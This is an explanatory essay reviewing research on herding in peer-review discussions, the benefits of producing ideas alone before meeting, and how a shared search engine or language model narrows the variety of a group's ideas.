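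The confidence interval is more informative than the lack of significance, because it makes a large effect in the expected direction unlikely. Many reviewers may have ignored the request, which would dilute any effect. The requests raised the share of discussions that the enthusiast began by 44 percentage points and lowered the critic's share by the same amount. If the requests could affect acceptance only for papers where they changed who spoke first, dividing the difference in acceptance rates by 0.44 corrects for the dilution. This raises the upper limit from 1 percentage point to about 2, which is still small.

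The score changes also don't suggest that reviewers followed the first speaker. On average, enthusiasts who began the discussion lowered their scores slightly and critics who began it raised theirs, while the other reviewers shifted enough in the opposite direction to keep the overall average the same. (The published article gives the enthusiasts' final average as 4.13, apparently by mistake, since a fall of 0.10 from 4.03 gives 3.93.) Reviewers seem to have moved towards the average of their independent opinions, whoever spoke first.

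Reviewers didn't move far, however. The standard deviation of a paper's scores fell only from about 1.1 to 0.9, so most of the disagreement remained. This makes the trial a poor test of the models in which early speakers gain influence as everyone adjusts, because those models predict little advantage for the opener when reviewers barely move. If three reviewers had moved halfway towards each speaker until they agreed, average scores in the two sets would have differed by about 0.4 points, which the trial clearly rules out. But if each reviewer speaks once and everyone moves only 7 percent of the way towards each speaker, disagreement falls by about a fifth, as it did at ICML, and the opener's advantage is roughly 0.01 points, too small for the trial to detect.

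### How far the result can be trusted

Stelmakh and colleagues list several weaknesses in their preprint, the most obvious being that they only compared discussions opened by reviewers with extreme scores. A reviewer with a middling score may seem more impartial and have more influence, but the trial wasn't designed to test this.

They also had to guess which papers were borderline. After the discussions, area chairs classed 30 percent of the papers in the trial as borderline, compared with 18 percent of the others. The selection was therefore better than chance, and some papers had presumably been borderline until their discussions settled them. Still, the person who opens a discussion can do little to change the outcome for a paper that was going to be rejected anyway, so including clear cases would have made an effect harder to see.

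Another worry is that the openers may not have argued for their initial scores. They could read the other reviews and the authors' reply before writing, so a critic might have opened by admitting to having been too harsh. This seems not to have happened often enough to spoil the comparison, since enthusiasts and critics who opened still gave final scores about a point apart.

Many reviewers also discussed more than one paper in the trial, so the papers were not fully independent. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis with 937 papers, none of which shared its most positive or most negative reviewer with another. The acceptance rate was 21 percent when they had asked the most positive reviewer to begin and 26 percent when they had asked the most negative. This difference was closer to significance (p = 0.079) and again in the opposite direction to herding.

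The result could easily be due to chance, especially as these papers are a subset of the ones in the main analysis. If it is real, Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that reviewers may respond to the direction in which the opener is moving, so a critic who has softened may encourage everyone else to soften too. However, other reviewers' scores don't support this, because the average score changed by the same tiny amount in both sets of discussions. Alternatively, replies may matter more than openings. When an enthusiast began, the researchers asked a critic to respond, and an area chair reading the discussion might remember the criticism best.

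### Why the reviewers did not follow

The ICML discussions differed from the earlier experiments in several ways, any of which might explain the contrast. The most important is probably that every reviewer had already written a review and chosen a score. A reviewer who has spent hours explaining why a paper deserves a 2 has her own reasons to weigh against an enthusiastic message, and some pride at stake. In cascade-model terms, she is also less likely to ignore her private information, because she has already put it in writing.

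Having already written a review may protect people from a misleading opening comment by making them stubborn, but stubborn reviewers would also resist good arguments. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, mention frequent complaints that reviewers change their scores too little after authors reply, and suggest that reviewers may be anchoring on their own first scores.

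The reviewers could also read everyone else's reviews before the discussion, so the opening message wasn't really the first contribution they saw. They had already seen two or three other opinions, each formed separately, and the opener's position was usually clear from his or her review. At ICML, everyone could have read Ben's original estimate, which nobody heard under the halfway rule.

Reviewers may still influence each other. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2019 randomized study by Teplitskiy and others, which found that social influence strongly affects experts' evaluations. Reading the other reviews at ICML may have influenced people a good deal, but that influence would have been equal in both sets of papers. The trial only tested whether the opening message had any further effect.

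Assigning the openers probably also reduced their influence. Some of them would have kept quiet if nobody had asked them to begin, so they were presumably less forceful, on average, than Dubrovsky's self-selected advocates. The other reviewers also didn't know who the openers were, so they couldn't defer to a famous professor. And the openers wrote instead of speaking, which had made influence more equal in Dubrovsky's groups.

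Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that the task may also have mattered. Reviewing a paper takes careful analysis, while the earlier experiments used what they call toy problems, and people may rely less on mental shortcuts when they are thinking hard. This is the least convincing of the explanations, because diagnosing a patient and reading a skin biopsy also take careful analysis, and other people's opinions misled doctors in both tasks.

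The trial can't show which of these differences removed the effect, or whether the effect would have occurred without them, because it had no arm in which reviewers discussed a paper without reviewing it first. A conference is unlikely to give up written reviews for an experiment, but for a random half of the papers it could hide each reviewer's review from the others until the discussion had been open for a few days. The opener's message would then be the first outside opinion reviewers saw. If they followed it, the protection against doing so at ICML must have come largely from reading all the reviews together. If they didn't, writing their own review first may be enough to prevent the effect.

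The effect of anonymity would be easier to test. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at another conference that randomly assigned reviewers and papers to anonymous or named discussions. Also randomizing who opens each discussion would show whether a well-known reviewer gains more than an unknown one by going first.

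In *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*, a summary for the Peer Review Congress, Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that "no specific measures to counteract herding are needed." That seems reasonable for conferences run like ICML, at least when it comes to choosing who opens the discussion. But reviewers at these conferences already write independent reviews before the discussion begins. The conclusion is much less reassuring for a hiring committee whose members arrive without written assessments and whose chair announces her favourite candidate.

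## Producing ideas alone before meeting

Members of a hiring committee could write down their views before they meet, as reviewers at ICML do. People who recommend this for brainstorming often blame the first speaker. Kellogg Insight's *Build a Better Brainstorm* (2014) quotes Loran Nordgren, a management professor who had designed an app that collects ideas in advance. He says that people in most sessions voice only half of their ideas, and he blames anchoring and pressure to conform. The best-known experiments find that people produce about twice as many ideas when they work alone, but the results mostly point to a different cause.

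### Waiting for a turn

Alex Osborn, who popularized brainstorming, claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They pooled the ideas of people who had worked alone into "nominal groups" of four, which produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 comparisons of nominal and real groups. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, all with pairs, were ties.

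Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why. They first tested free riding, because people may put in less effort when only the group's total counts. They gave 48 schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Half the boys expected the researchers to assess each person's output, and half expected them to assess only the pooled output of four people.

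| | Ideas when boys expected personal assessment | Ideas when they expected pooled assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four | 32.3 | 23.7 |
| Nominal groups of four | 84.3 | 64.7 |

Personal assessment helped, but working alone helped far more. The nominal groups, whose members worked alone, also had more good ideas, about nine compared with two or three, but their ideas were no better on average.

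The next possible explanation was fear of judgment. Students brainstorming alone produced far fewer ideas if they thought that judges or other students would evaluate them. But when Diehl and Stroebe repeated this with both real and nominal groups, the threat of evaluation did not reduce the nominal groups' output significantly more than the real groups'. If people in real groups were already holding back for fear of each other, it should have. The experiment had only 16 groups, though, so it could have missed a difference.

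The last experiment isolated the effect of waiting. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment, some around a table and the rest in separate rooms. In most of the separate rooms, a panel of lights showed when anyone in a group of four was speaking. Some students had to wait until the lights were off to speak, and only some of them could hear the others.

| | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|
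| Around a table | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing each other | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, not hearing each other | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 102.7 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106.0 |

Having to wait for a turn to speak cut the number of ideas by about half, even when the students couldn't hear each other. This effect is called production blocking. Nobody can anchor on an idea they haven't heard, so groups would lose ideas this way even if members never influenced each other. Fixation can also happen without blocking, since Kohn and Smith's students could all type at once and still fixated on each other's ideas.

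Talk filled only 73 percent of the session around the table, so it is a little surprising that waiting does so much harm. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so someone who is saving one for her turn may not develop the next. They also suggest that people in a group feel less obliged to fill the time, since others are talking.

The experiment doesn't show that hearing other people's ideas is harmless. It had three groups in each condition, too few to tell whether the difference between 37.7 and 45.7 was real. Diehl and Stroebe also counted ideas but not the categories they fell into, so they could have missed a narrower range of ideas.

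If blocking is the main problem, letting everyone type at once should remove much of the gap between individuals and groups. In *Individual and group electronic brainstorming in an industrial setting*, Dornburg, Hendrickson and Davidson (2008) had employees brainstorm by computer about real problems in their organization. Individuals produced at least as many ideas as groups, a much weaker result than producing twice as many.

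### Ten minutes alone

Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas alone, then meet to discuss and evaluate them. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) compared this arrangement with working together throughout. It focused on the best ideas because a company looking for a new product would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 decent ones.

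The 44 participants, students from a product design course, tried both arrangements in groups of four. In one, the group spent 30 minutes together thinking of new products for students. In the other, members worked alone for ten minutes, ranked their own ideas, and then spent 20 minutes together sharing them and adding more. In both, the group then had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas. One task was about sports products and the other about products for student rooms, and the researchers varied the order of both the tasks and the arrangements.

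The students produced 443 ideas. A panel of 41 business students rated each idea's commercial value from 1 to 10, and 88 potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product.

| | Alone first | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Business value of all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Business value of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Business value of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |
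| Purchase rating of all ideas | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Purchase rating of the five best ideas | 6.20 | 5.30 |
| Purchase rating of the five ideas the group chose | 4.95 | 4.63 |

Ten minutes alone more than doubled the number of ideas and slightly raised their average quality. The difference in quality was much larger among the best ideas, partly for a statistical reason. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best five of 28 will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best five of 12 only about 0.9. A group that avoids blocking therefore tends to have better top ideas even if solo work does nothing to prevent anchoring. The experiment can't separate the two benefits, because the same ten minutes freed people both from waiting to speak and from hearing each other.

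Most of the advantage of starting alone disappeared when the groups chose their favourite ideas. On business value, the five best ideas from groups that had started alone averaged 6.03, but the five they picked averaged 4.63, about the same as their ideas overall. The other groups' choices scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Customers still rated the choices of groups that had started alone higher, but the gap was much smaller than the gap between the groups' best ideas.

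Girotra and colleagues conclude that groups whose members started alone were still better judges. Their rankings correlated with the panels' at 0.16 for business value and 0.18 for purchase ratings, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for groups that had worked together throughout. All four correlations are close to zero, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The rankings that members made alone, before the discussion, agreed with the panels better than either kind of group ranking did. A chair who collects ideas before a meeting might benefit from collecting private rankings too.

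The experiment also tested Osborn's advice to build on other people's ideas. Three judges scored how many of three features, such as the type of product and its main benefit, each idea shared with the one just before it. Ideas from groups that worked together throughout shared 2.41 features on average, compared with 2.20 for groups whose members started alone. This extra similarity did not lead to more or better ideas, and in one analysis it was associated with lower quality.

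One would expect this if people were following the previous speaker instead of improving on her idea. But the score is a crude measure of building on ideas. A group may get no credit for combining two ideas raised ten minutes apart, while someone who names three kinds of running shoe in a row gets the top score.

An earlier version of the research reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the best ideas. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* describes a January 2008 working paper in which groups that worked together throughout came up with both the very best ideas and the very worst. It quotes Girotra recommending a pure brainstorming group for anyone who wants the single best idea. In the published article, the difference in the variability of idea quality is inconclusive, and the best ideas come from groups whose members started alone. Both versions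 found that starting alone produces more ideas, so that finding deserves more confidence than the one about the best ideas.

### Where order comes back

Girotra's groups could share their solo ideas however they liked. Other procedures control sharing more tightly, but each still has a point at which an early contribution can gain too much influence.

In the nominal group technique, a facilitator asks a question and each member silently writes a list of answers. The members then take turns reading out one idea at a time, while the facilitator writes them on a shared list, until nobody has any left. They discuss the list to clarify it, and then each member privately ranks or votes on the ideas.

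Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe use this technique to explain the shop's fall in sales. Ana reads out "checkout page" and Ben reads out "payment button". Chloe has written "competitor's sale", but after hearing two ideas about page design she may decide that hers is off the subject and skip it. The facilitator can prevent this by collecting the sheets before anyone reads from them. The discussion may also start at the top of the list and run out of time before the end, so it helps to start somewhere else or to give each idea a fixed number of minutes. These precautions don't help if the facilitator has already framed the problem by asking "What is wrong with the checkout page?"

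Reading out ideas in turn also makes it harder for members to leave the work to others, because the group is waiting for each person's answer. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1972 study in which brainstorming groups produced more ideas when members had to contribute in a fixed order and say "pass" if they had nothing to add.

In 6-3-5 brainwriting, six people each write three ideas on a sheet in five minutes, then pass the sheet to a neighbour, who reads it and adds three more. Six rounds take half an hour and can produce 108 ideas (*Group Ideation with Brainwriting*, 2022). Only the first 18 are independent, because from the second round on everyone writes underneath somebody else's ideas.

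The group therefore has six opening contributions instead of one, which should keep it from concentrating on a single topic. But later contributions to each sheet can still follow the first. Kershaw, Peterson and Bhowmick (2016), in *The Influence of Group Interaction on Creativity in Engineering Design*, studied 180 engineering students who used a modified version of the method to redesign a litter picker. Each student spent ten minutes sketching three designs, then passed them around a group of four to six people, who had five minutes at a time to change or comment on them. Everyone used a different colour, so the researchers could see who had added what.

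Of the 290 designs with some originality, the person who started the sheet made the most original contribution to 212, or 73 percent. Another member did so for 42, and several members tied for the remaining 36. Designs were also more original when the person who started the sheet made the most original contribution than when another member did.

The originators may have fixed the direction of the design, leaving the others to add details. But they also had a blank page and twice as long to work, so we would expect them to contribute more even if nobody felt bound by their sketches. Kershaw and colleagues cite an earlier study in which designs became more original as they were passed around the group, so later contributors apparently added original ideas too.

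The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is for experts who have to estimate something, such as the probability of a flood or the number of fish in a lake. Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first makes experts less likely to settle on a best guess and then set the limits too close to it. The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the experts discuss their evidence and what the question means. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by averaging.

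Nobody has to agree, so a forceful expert can't hold out until the others give in. She can still sway their second estimates by speaking first in the discussion, but the procedure records the change in their estimates. If Ana, Ben and Chloe first put the chance that the page is to blame at 80, 20 and 20 percent, the average is 40. If their second estimates are 75, 50 and 40, the average rises to 55, and the facilitator can ask Ben and Chloe what evidence changed their minds. The record is less useful if everyone saw a misleading number beforehand, as de Wilde's groups did.

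Another way to reduce the influence of order is to show everyone's ideas at once. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) proposes that people work privately with a language model, which then pools their ideas, removes the names and groups near-duplicates before discussion begins. This procedure is untested, and one idea would still be listed first.

Anonymity alone may have little effect. University of Stuttgart's *Between anonymity and visibility in brainstorming* describes two field experiments in which people worked alone and anonymously, but the organizers later named whoever had submitted the highest-rated ideas. In the first experiment, the results of this arrangement did not differ significantly from those of full anonymity or of using names throughout. In the second, it led to more novel ideas, but not to a larger number of ideas.

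### The best ideas come early

Solo work also changes the value of early contributions. When people start thinking only as a session begins, they usually produce common ideas first and unusual ones later, which is a reason to distrust the first ideas and keep going. Ahn, Van Swol and colleagues (2023), in *Innovative ideas desire earlier communication*, expected the opposite in groups whose members had already worked alone, because they thought people would present their most appealing ideas first to make a good impression.

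The quality of ideas in these group sessions peaked early and then fell quickly. High-quality ideas declined both in number and as a share of all ideas. New categories of ideas also became rarer at first, but that decline eventually stopped, so a longer meeting might still add variety. The pattern fits the researchers' explanation, although people might also begin with their best ideas to save time.

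If this is right, a group has better reason to pay attention to early contributions when its members have prepared. In the nominal group technique, members may each give their favourite idea in the first round. But the group has no reason to prefer Ana's favourite to Chloe's just because Ana sat nearer the facilitator and spoke first. An appealing idea may also be wrong. Someone who wants to impress her colleagues may start with a clever theory about the checkout page and keep "maybe the payment system is broken" for later.

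### What solo work costs

The most obvious drawback of working alone first is the time it takes. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1952 experiment with the game Twenty Questions, in which groups found answers sooner than individuals but used more total working time. If the shop is losing money every hour, it may be worth having three people meet immediately. Otherwise, solo work can replace part of the meeting, as in Girotra's experiment, where both arrangements took the same time.

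More ideas also take longer to evaluate. Girotra's groups had five minutes to choose, which gave those that had worked together throughout about 25 seconds per idea and those that had started alone about 11. Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, report some evidence that groups with many ideas choose less original ones. They also describe a bias towards feasible ideas, so the unusual ideas that solo work protects may be the first that groups reject. They suggest having members mark promising ideas as they go, then discussing only those with the most marks.

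People who have worked alone may also grow attached to what they wrote, as the ICML reviewers perhaps did, but this doesn't seem to make them especially bad judges of their own ideas. Girotra's participants ranked their own ideas better than their groups did, and Paulus and colleagues cite another study in which people who evaluated their own ideas were better at picking the best ones. Attachment probably matters more when members have to compare their favourites with each other's. If they vote privately at the end, they at least don't have to give way in public.

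Working alone throughout doesn't solve poor selection either. Ahn (2022), in *A Systems Model of Ideation*, compared people who worked alone and then met with people who never met. Those who met chose more useful ideas when the researchers told them to be critical, and reported being more engaged. Individuals selected ideas that were more useful than the ones they rejected only in that condition. The improvement seems to have come from the meeting rather than the solo work.

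Groups may be even more useful after they have chosen an idea. *Beyond Idea Generation* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants developed an idea that the researchers had already selected. Interactive groups received higher ratings for marketability and overall quality than nominal groups or individuals did. But an earlier experiment in the same article found no difference in the ratings.

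### Which should come first

These studies give good reasons to combine solo work with a meeting, but less evidence about which should come first. In a 1969 experiment that Ahn describes, Rotter and Portugal tried both orders. Groups that combined solo and group work produced more ideas than groups that worked together throughout, but fewer than people who worked alone throughout. Kershaw and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Baruah and Paulus in which people who worked alone and then together had more ideas than those who did the reverse.

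Alternating several times between solo and group work makes the order matter less. *Hybrid Brainwriting* (Korde, 2014) reports three studies in which people shared ideas in writing and switched between working alone and working as a group. In the first study, those who started alone produced slightly more ideas than those who started as a group, and significantly more than people who worked alone throughout. In the other two studies, those who started alone and then alternated still produced more ideas than people who worked as a group throughout, but not more than people who worked alone throughout. Writing reduces blocking, so the advantage of solo work depends on whether the group would otherwise be talking or writing.

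A solo session after the meeting is also useful. Paulus and colleagues argue that other people's ideas set off more associations than members can express at the time, and that members lose many of these if they can't write them down. Associations Now's *Wanna Improve Creativity?* (2018) describes an experiment in which groups tackled a complex problem while working closely together, interacting occasionally or working in isolation. Isolation was good for producing outstanding individual solutions, constant contact was good for producing consistently decent ones, and occasional contact did both.

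*Solo Thinking Still Essential* (Ahn and Park, 2026), the most recent review of the question, takes its title from Osborn's 1953 book. Osborn, whose claims later researchers set out to refute, had himself advised people to think alone as well as in groups. Ahn and Park find that working alone either before or after meeting may produce more ideas than working together throughout, and that starting alone may also help with selecting ideas. Few studies compare the two orders directly, and their results are mixed. How long people should work alone before they meet is also largely unexplored.

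Ahn and Park also look at companies known for innovation, such as the design firm IDEO. These companies mostly have people work alone first and meet when they get stuck, but they meet first when members lack basic information. That exception would apply to the shop if Chloe didn't know that sales had also fallen in the phone app, since she might waste her ten minutes alone thinking about faults in the new checkout page. Somebody should tell her before she starts writing, but that person would be making the first contribution. It would be safer to give her the sales figures for the app and website than a theory about them, much as Maier wanted groups to discuss a problem before proposing solutions.

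## Working alone with the same search engine or language model

Working alone gives a group several starting points only if its members begin from different places. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe go to separate rooms to list possible reasons for the fall in sales, and each types "why do sales fall after a website redesign?" into the same search engine. They all open the top result, which mentions confusing menus, slow pages and badly placed payment buttons. When they compare lists, all three have written "payment button". Although they haven't spoken to each other, the web page was the first contribution to all three lists. Their agreement looks like three independent findings, but it comes from a single page. And because their question mentioned the redesign, the page was unlikely to mention other causes, such as a competitor's sale.

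### Uses for an umbrella

In *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* (2025), Oppenheimer and Patterson measured what a group loses when its members use the same search engine. They gave 244 students three minutes to type as many uses as they could for either an umbrella or a shield. They randomly assigned some to use Google and the rest to stay on the survey page, while an assistant discreetly watched. At the time, a search for uses of an umbrella led to a page with ten suggestions, such as a walking stick or self-defence. A search for uses of a shield produced only two, blocking attacks and hitting people.

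The researchers then formed nominal groups by computer. For every group size from 1 to 20, they drew 10,000 random groups from the students who had searched and 10,000 from those who hadn't, and counted the distinct uses in each group.

Students who searched Google listed 9.7 uses for the umbrella on average, compared with 7.8 for students without Google. But this lead shrank as the groups grew, and from nine members upwards, the groups that hadn't searched had more distinct uses. One student who searched listed about two more uses than one who didn't, so in a group of nine where everyone had searched, the other eight members must have added at least two fewer distinct uses between them, or about a quarter of a use less per person.

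Of the 68 students who searched Google for umbrella uses, 13 gave the same first three answers in the same order, and another eight shared a different set of three. Thirty-one uses each came from only one student, 20 of them from the 55 students without Google and 11 from the 68 with it.

The shield results are harder to interpret. Groups without Google did better at every size, but copying can't be the reason, because students who searched gave fewer of the common answers. They may have spent part of their three minutes on a search that found almost nothing.

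Better support comes from an earlier experiment by Oliva and Storm, in which 297 people listed up to five uses each for a brick, a nail, a paper clip and a safety pin. Oppenheimer and Patterson had five people sort these answers into distinct uses, each in their own way. For every sorter and every object, groups without Google gained an advantage as they grew. About four fifths of the lists had reached the limit of five, so the advantage must have come mainly from less overlap between people. (These 20 results all come from the same 297 people, so they are not 20 separate confirmations.)

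It is less clear whether searching keeps a group from reaching its best ideas. Two raters scored the umbrella and shield ideas but disagreed so much that the researchers analysed their scores separately. Groups without Google had more of the highly creative ideas in six of eight comparisons, but five of the eight comparisons on novelty were ties. In Oliva and Storm's data, 19 of the 20 ideas with a perfect creativity score came from people without Google, a striking result from a very small sample.

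### Nine toys with the same name

A language model writes a new answer for each person, so people who consult the same one might still get different ideas. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch examined this in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), using data from experiments by Lee and Chung. Each participant in those experiments had submitted one idea for a task, such as thinking of a gift or inventing a toy, while using ChatGPT, web searches or neither.

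Judges rated ChatGPT users' ideas as more creative on average. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result from the original data and code, but they didn't rerun the experiments.

Meincke and colleagues pooled the ideas and measured how similar they were in meaning. In 37 of 45 comparisons, the ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse, according to Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. When asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, ChatGPT users produced ideas that overlapped with others 94 percent of the time, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". All the ideas from people who worked unaided were unique.

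Someone who rates one Build-a-Breeze Castle can't tell that there are eight more, so the ratings of single ideas missed the loss entirely.

The participants were partly responsible for the overlap. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that they often typed similar requests. In the article, Meincke explains that repeated requests draw on "the same underlying distribution" of likely answers. One of the experiments showed no clear drop in diversity, perhaps because the task left little room for variety.

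Web searches seem to have done no such harm here. According to Axios' *Study* (2025), people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts. There is probably no web page listing toys made from a brick and a fan, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the umbrella result. A shared tool narrows the pool of ideas when it gives everyone the same suggestions, and a search engine can only do that if a suitable list exists.

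Lee and Chung's participants used GPT-3.5, now an old model. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models produced more diverse ideas, though still less diverse than people's.

They also give a good reason not to worry too much about diversity. They compared ideas from GPT-4 and from people for new products that college students could buy for under $50. Judged by potential customers' willingness to buy, the model's ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top tenth. A company that needs one good product may gain more from better ideas than it loses from overlapping ones. The shop's problem is different because only some explanations are true, and more well-argued versions of a wrong explanation don't help.

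### Before or after seeing the suggestions

If a shared source is harmful because people consult it first, consulting it later should limit the harm. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, such as the claim that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own.

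People who started alone finished with ideas less similar to the model's, scoring 0.65 on the researchers' measure compared with 0.90 for those who had the model from the start. They also had more ideas, 5.6 compared with 3.9, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the difference in similarity is almost automatic, since people can't copy suggestions they haven't seen. The procedure is meant to have this effect, since it puts three independent ideas on each list before the model adds anything.

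One participant who had used the model from the start said it gave ideas similar to what they were already thinking, which made it "difficult to think of something more creative". But the variety within each person's list did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and the researchers didn't measure the variety of everyone's ideas combined.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) measured how varied a pool of metaphors was when people wrote with or without a language model. In the study, 644 people wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, each with a short explanation. Some worked without a model. Some first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. The rest wrote their own metaphor, and then the model suggested explanations for it. The study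 scored each metaphor by its similarity to the average of the others on the same topic, so a higher score means a less varied pool.

| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Own metaphor first, then suggested explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| Suggested metaphors first | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Seeing the model's metaphors first made people's metaphors more alike, while writing their own first made no significant difference. Among native speakers, the suggestions raised similarity by 0.036, which is more than the difference between native and non-native speakers working without the model.

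Judges who didn't know how people had produced the metaphors rated them from 0 to 100. Suggested metaphors raised scores for aptness and explanation by three to four points in both language groups, and scores for novelty and surprise by about five points, but only among native speakers. As with the toys, the metaphors were typically better but less varied as a group.

The experiment doesn't quite show that thinking first protects people, because those who wrote their own metaphors never saw any from the model. They might have abandoned theirs if they had. When the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, the responses from this group were also significantly more alike than those from people without a model. A cleaner test would show everyone the same suggestions, either before or after they wrote their own metaphors, and compare how alike the responses were in each group.

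In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a first contributor plan each story, another write it, and others review and revise it twice. Stories produced entirely by GPT-4 Turbo were rated more creative than stories produced entirely by people (5.10 compared with 4.35 on a seven-point scale), but they were much less diverse (0.19 compared with 0.53).

The researchers then gave one role to people and left the rest to the model. When people made the plan, the stories were more diverse and just as creative as the model's own, and the extra diversity lasted through all the later stages. When people wrote the story from the model's plan, diversity rose much less, even though the instructions encouraged them to add their own ideas, which would make sense if the plan had already settled most of the story. People also made the stories more diverse when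 they did the revising instead of the planning, but the stories were less creative.

### Sensible for one person, costly for the group

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to a 2022 study by Rastogi and others on the grounds that people should follow a good source. Participants in the study predicted whether students would pass a class, with advice from a statistical model. The researchers told them the model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice examples to match, but in the main task of the second experiment it was right only about 60 percent of the time. When the model was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it, which the researchers attributed to anchoring bias.

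Collins replies that the participants had every reason to trust the model. The advice also helped them when it was right, and they could have avoided its mistakes only by ignoring it altogether. He adds that in most such studies people give a model's advice too little weight. He is right that following advice doesn't by itself show anchoring, any more than following a well-informed colleague does.

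A group can lose its independence even if no one is biased. Suppose a source is right 85 percent of the time about a question with two possible answers, and each person is right 70 percent of the time without it. Each person then does better by following the source. If three people all follow it, the group is right 85 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a majority vote of three people working independently without it. With seven people, the independent vote is right 87 percent of the time, but following the source still gives 85 percent because everyone gives the same answer. A shared source can therefore make a small group more accurate than independent work would, but a larger group less accurate.

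The seven can do better still if they first answer alone, then count the source as two extra votes. They will then be right 92 percent of the time, assuming that everyone's mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic for colleagues with the same training. A group can thus use a good source and stay independent, as long as it doesn't count the source once for each member.

Whether a person working alone should consult the source first depends on how much time they have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read seven documents and write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. With only ten minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone tended to do better, and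 people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. The scores don't measure how much different people's essays overlapped, so a group in a hurry might write better but less varied essays if its members use the chatbot from the start.

Individuals have little reason to protect the variety of a group's ideas. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, the arrangement that reduced this variety also raised the average writer's ratings. Oppenheimer and Patterson suggest that search engines may create a "tragedy of the commons" for creativity. Somebody responsible for the whole group, such as the meeting's chair, therefore has to arrange for people to think before they consult a search engine or language model.

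If people need a source from the start, the chair can give them different ones. Terwiesch and colleagues raised the diversity of models' ideas almost to the human level with methods such as pooling ideas from different companies' models and giving a model random personas or design constraints. Dong and Yakura doubt that spreading people across companies' models would help much, because different models often give similar answers. But they tested three models without pooling the results, so Terwiesch and colleagues' evidence is more direct.

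At the shop, different sources could simply mean different records. Ana could read the customers' complaints while Ben checks competitors' prices and Chloe goes through the payment logs. After all three have written down what they found, they could ask a language model what they missed.
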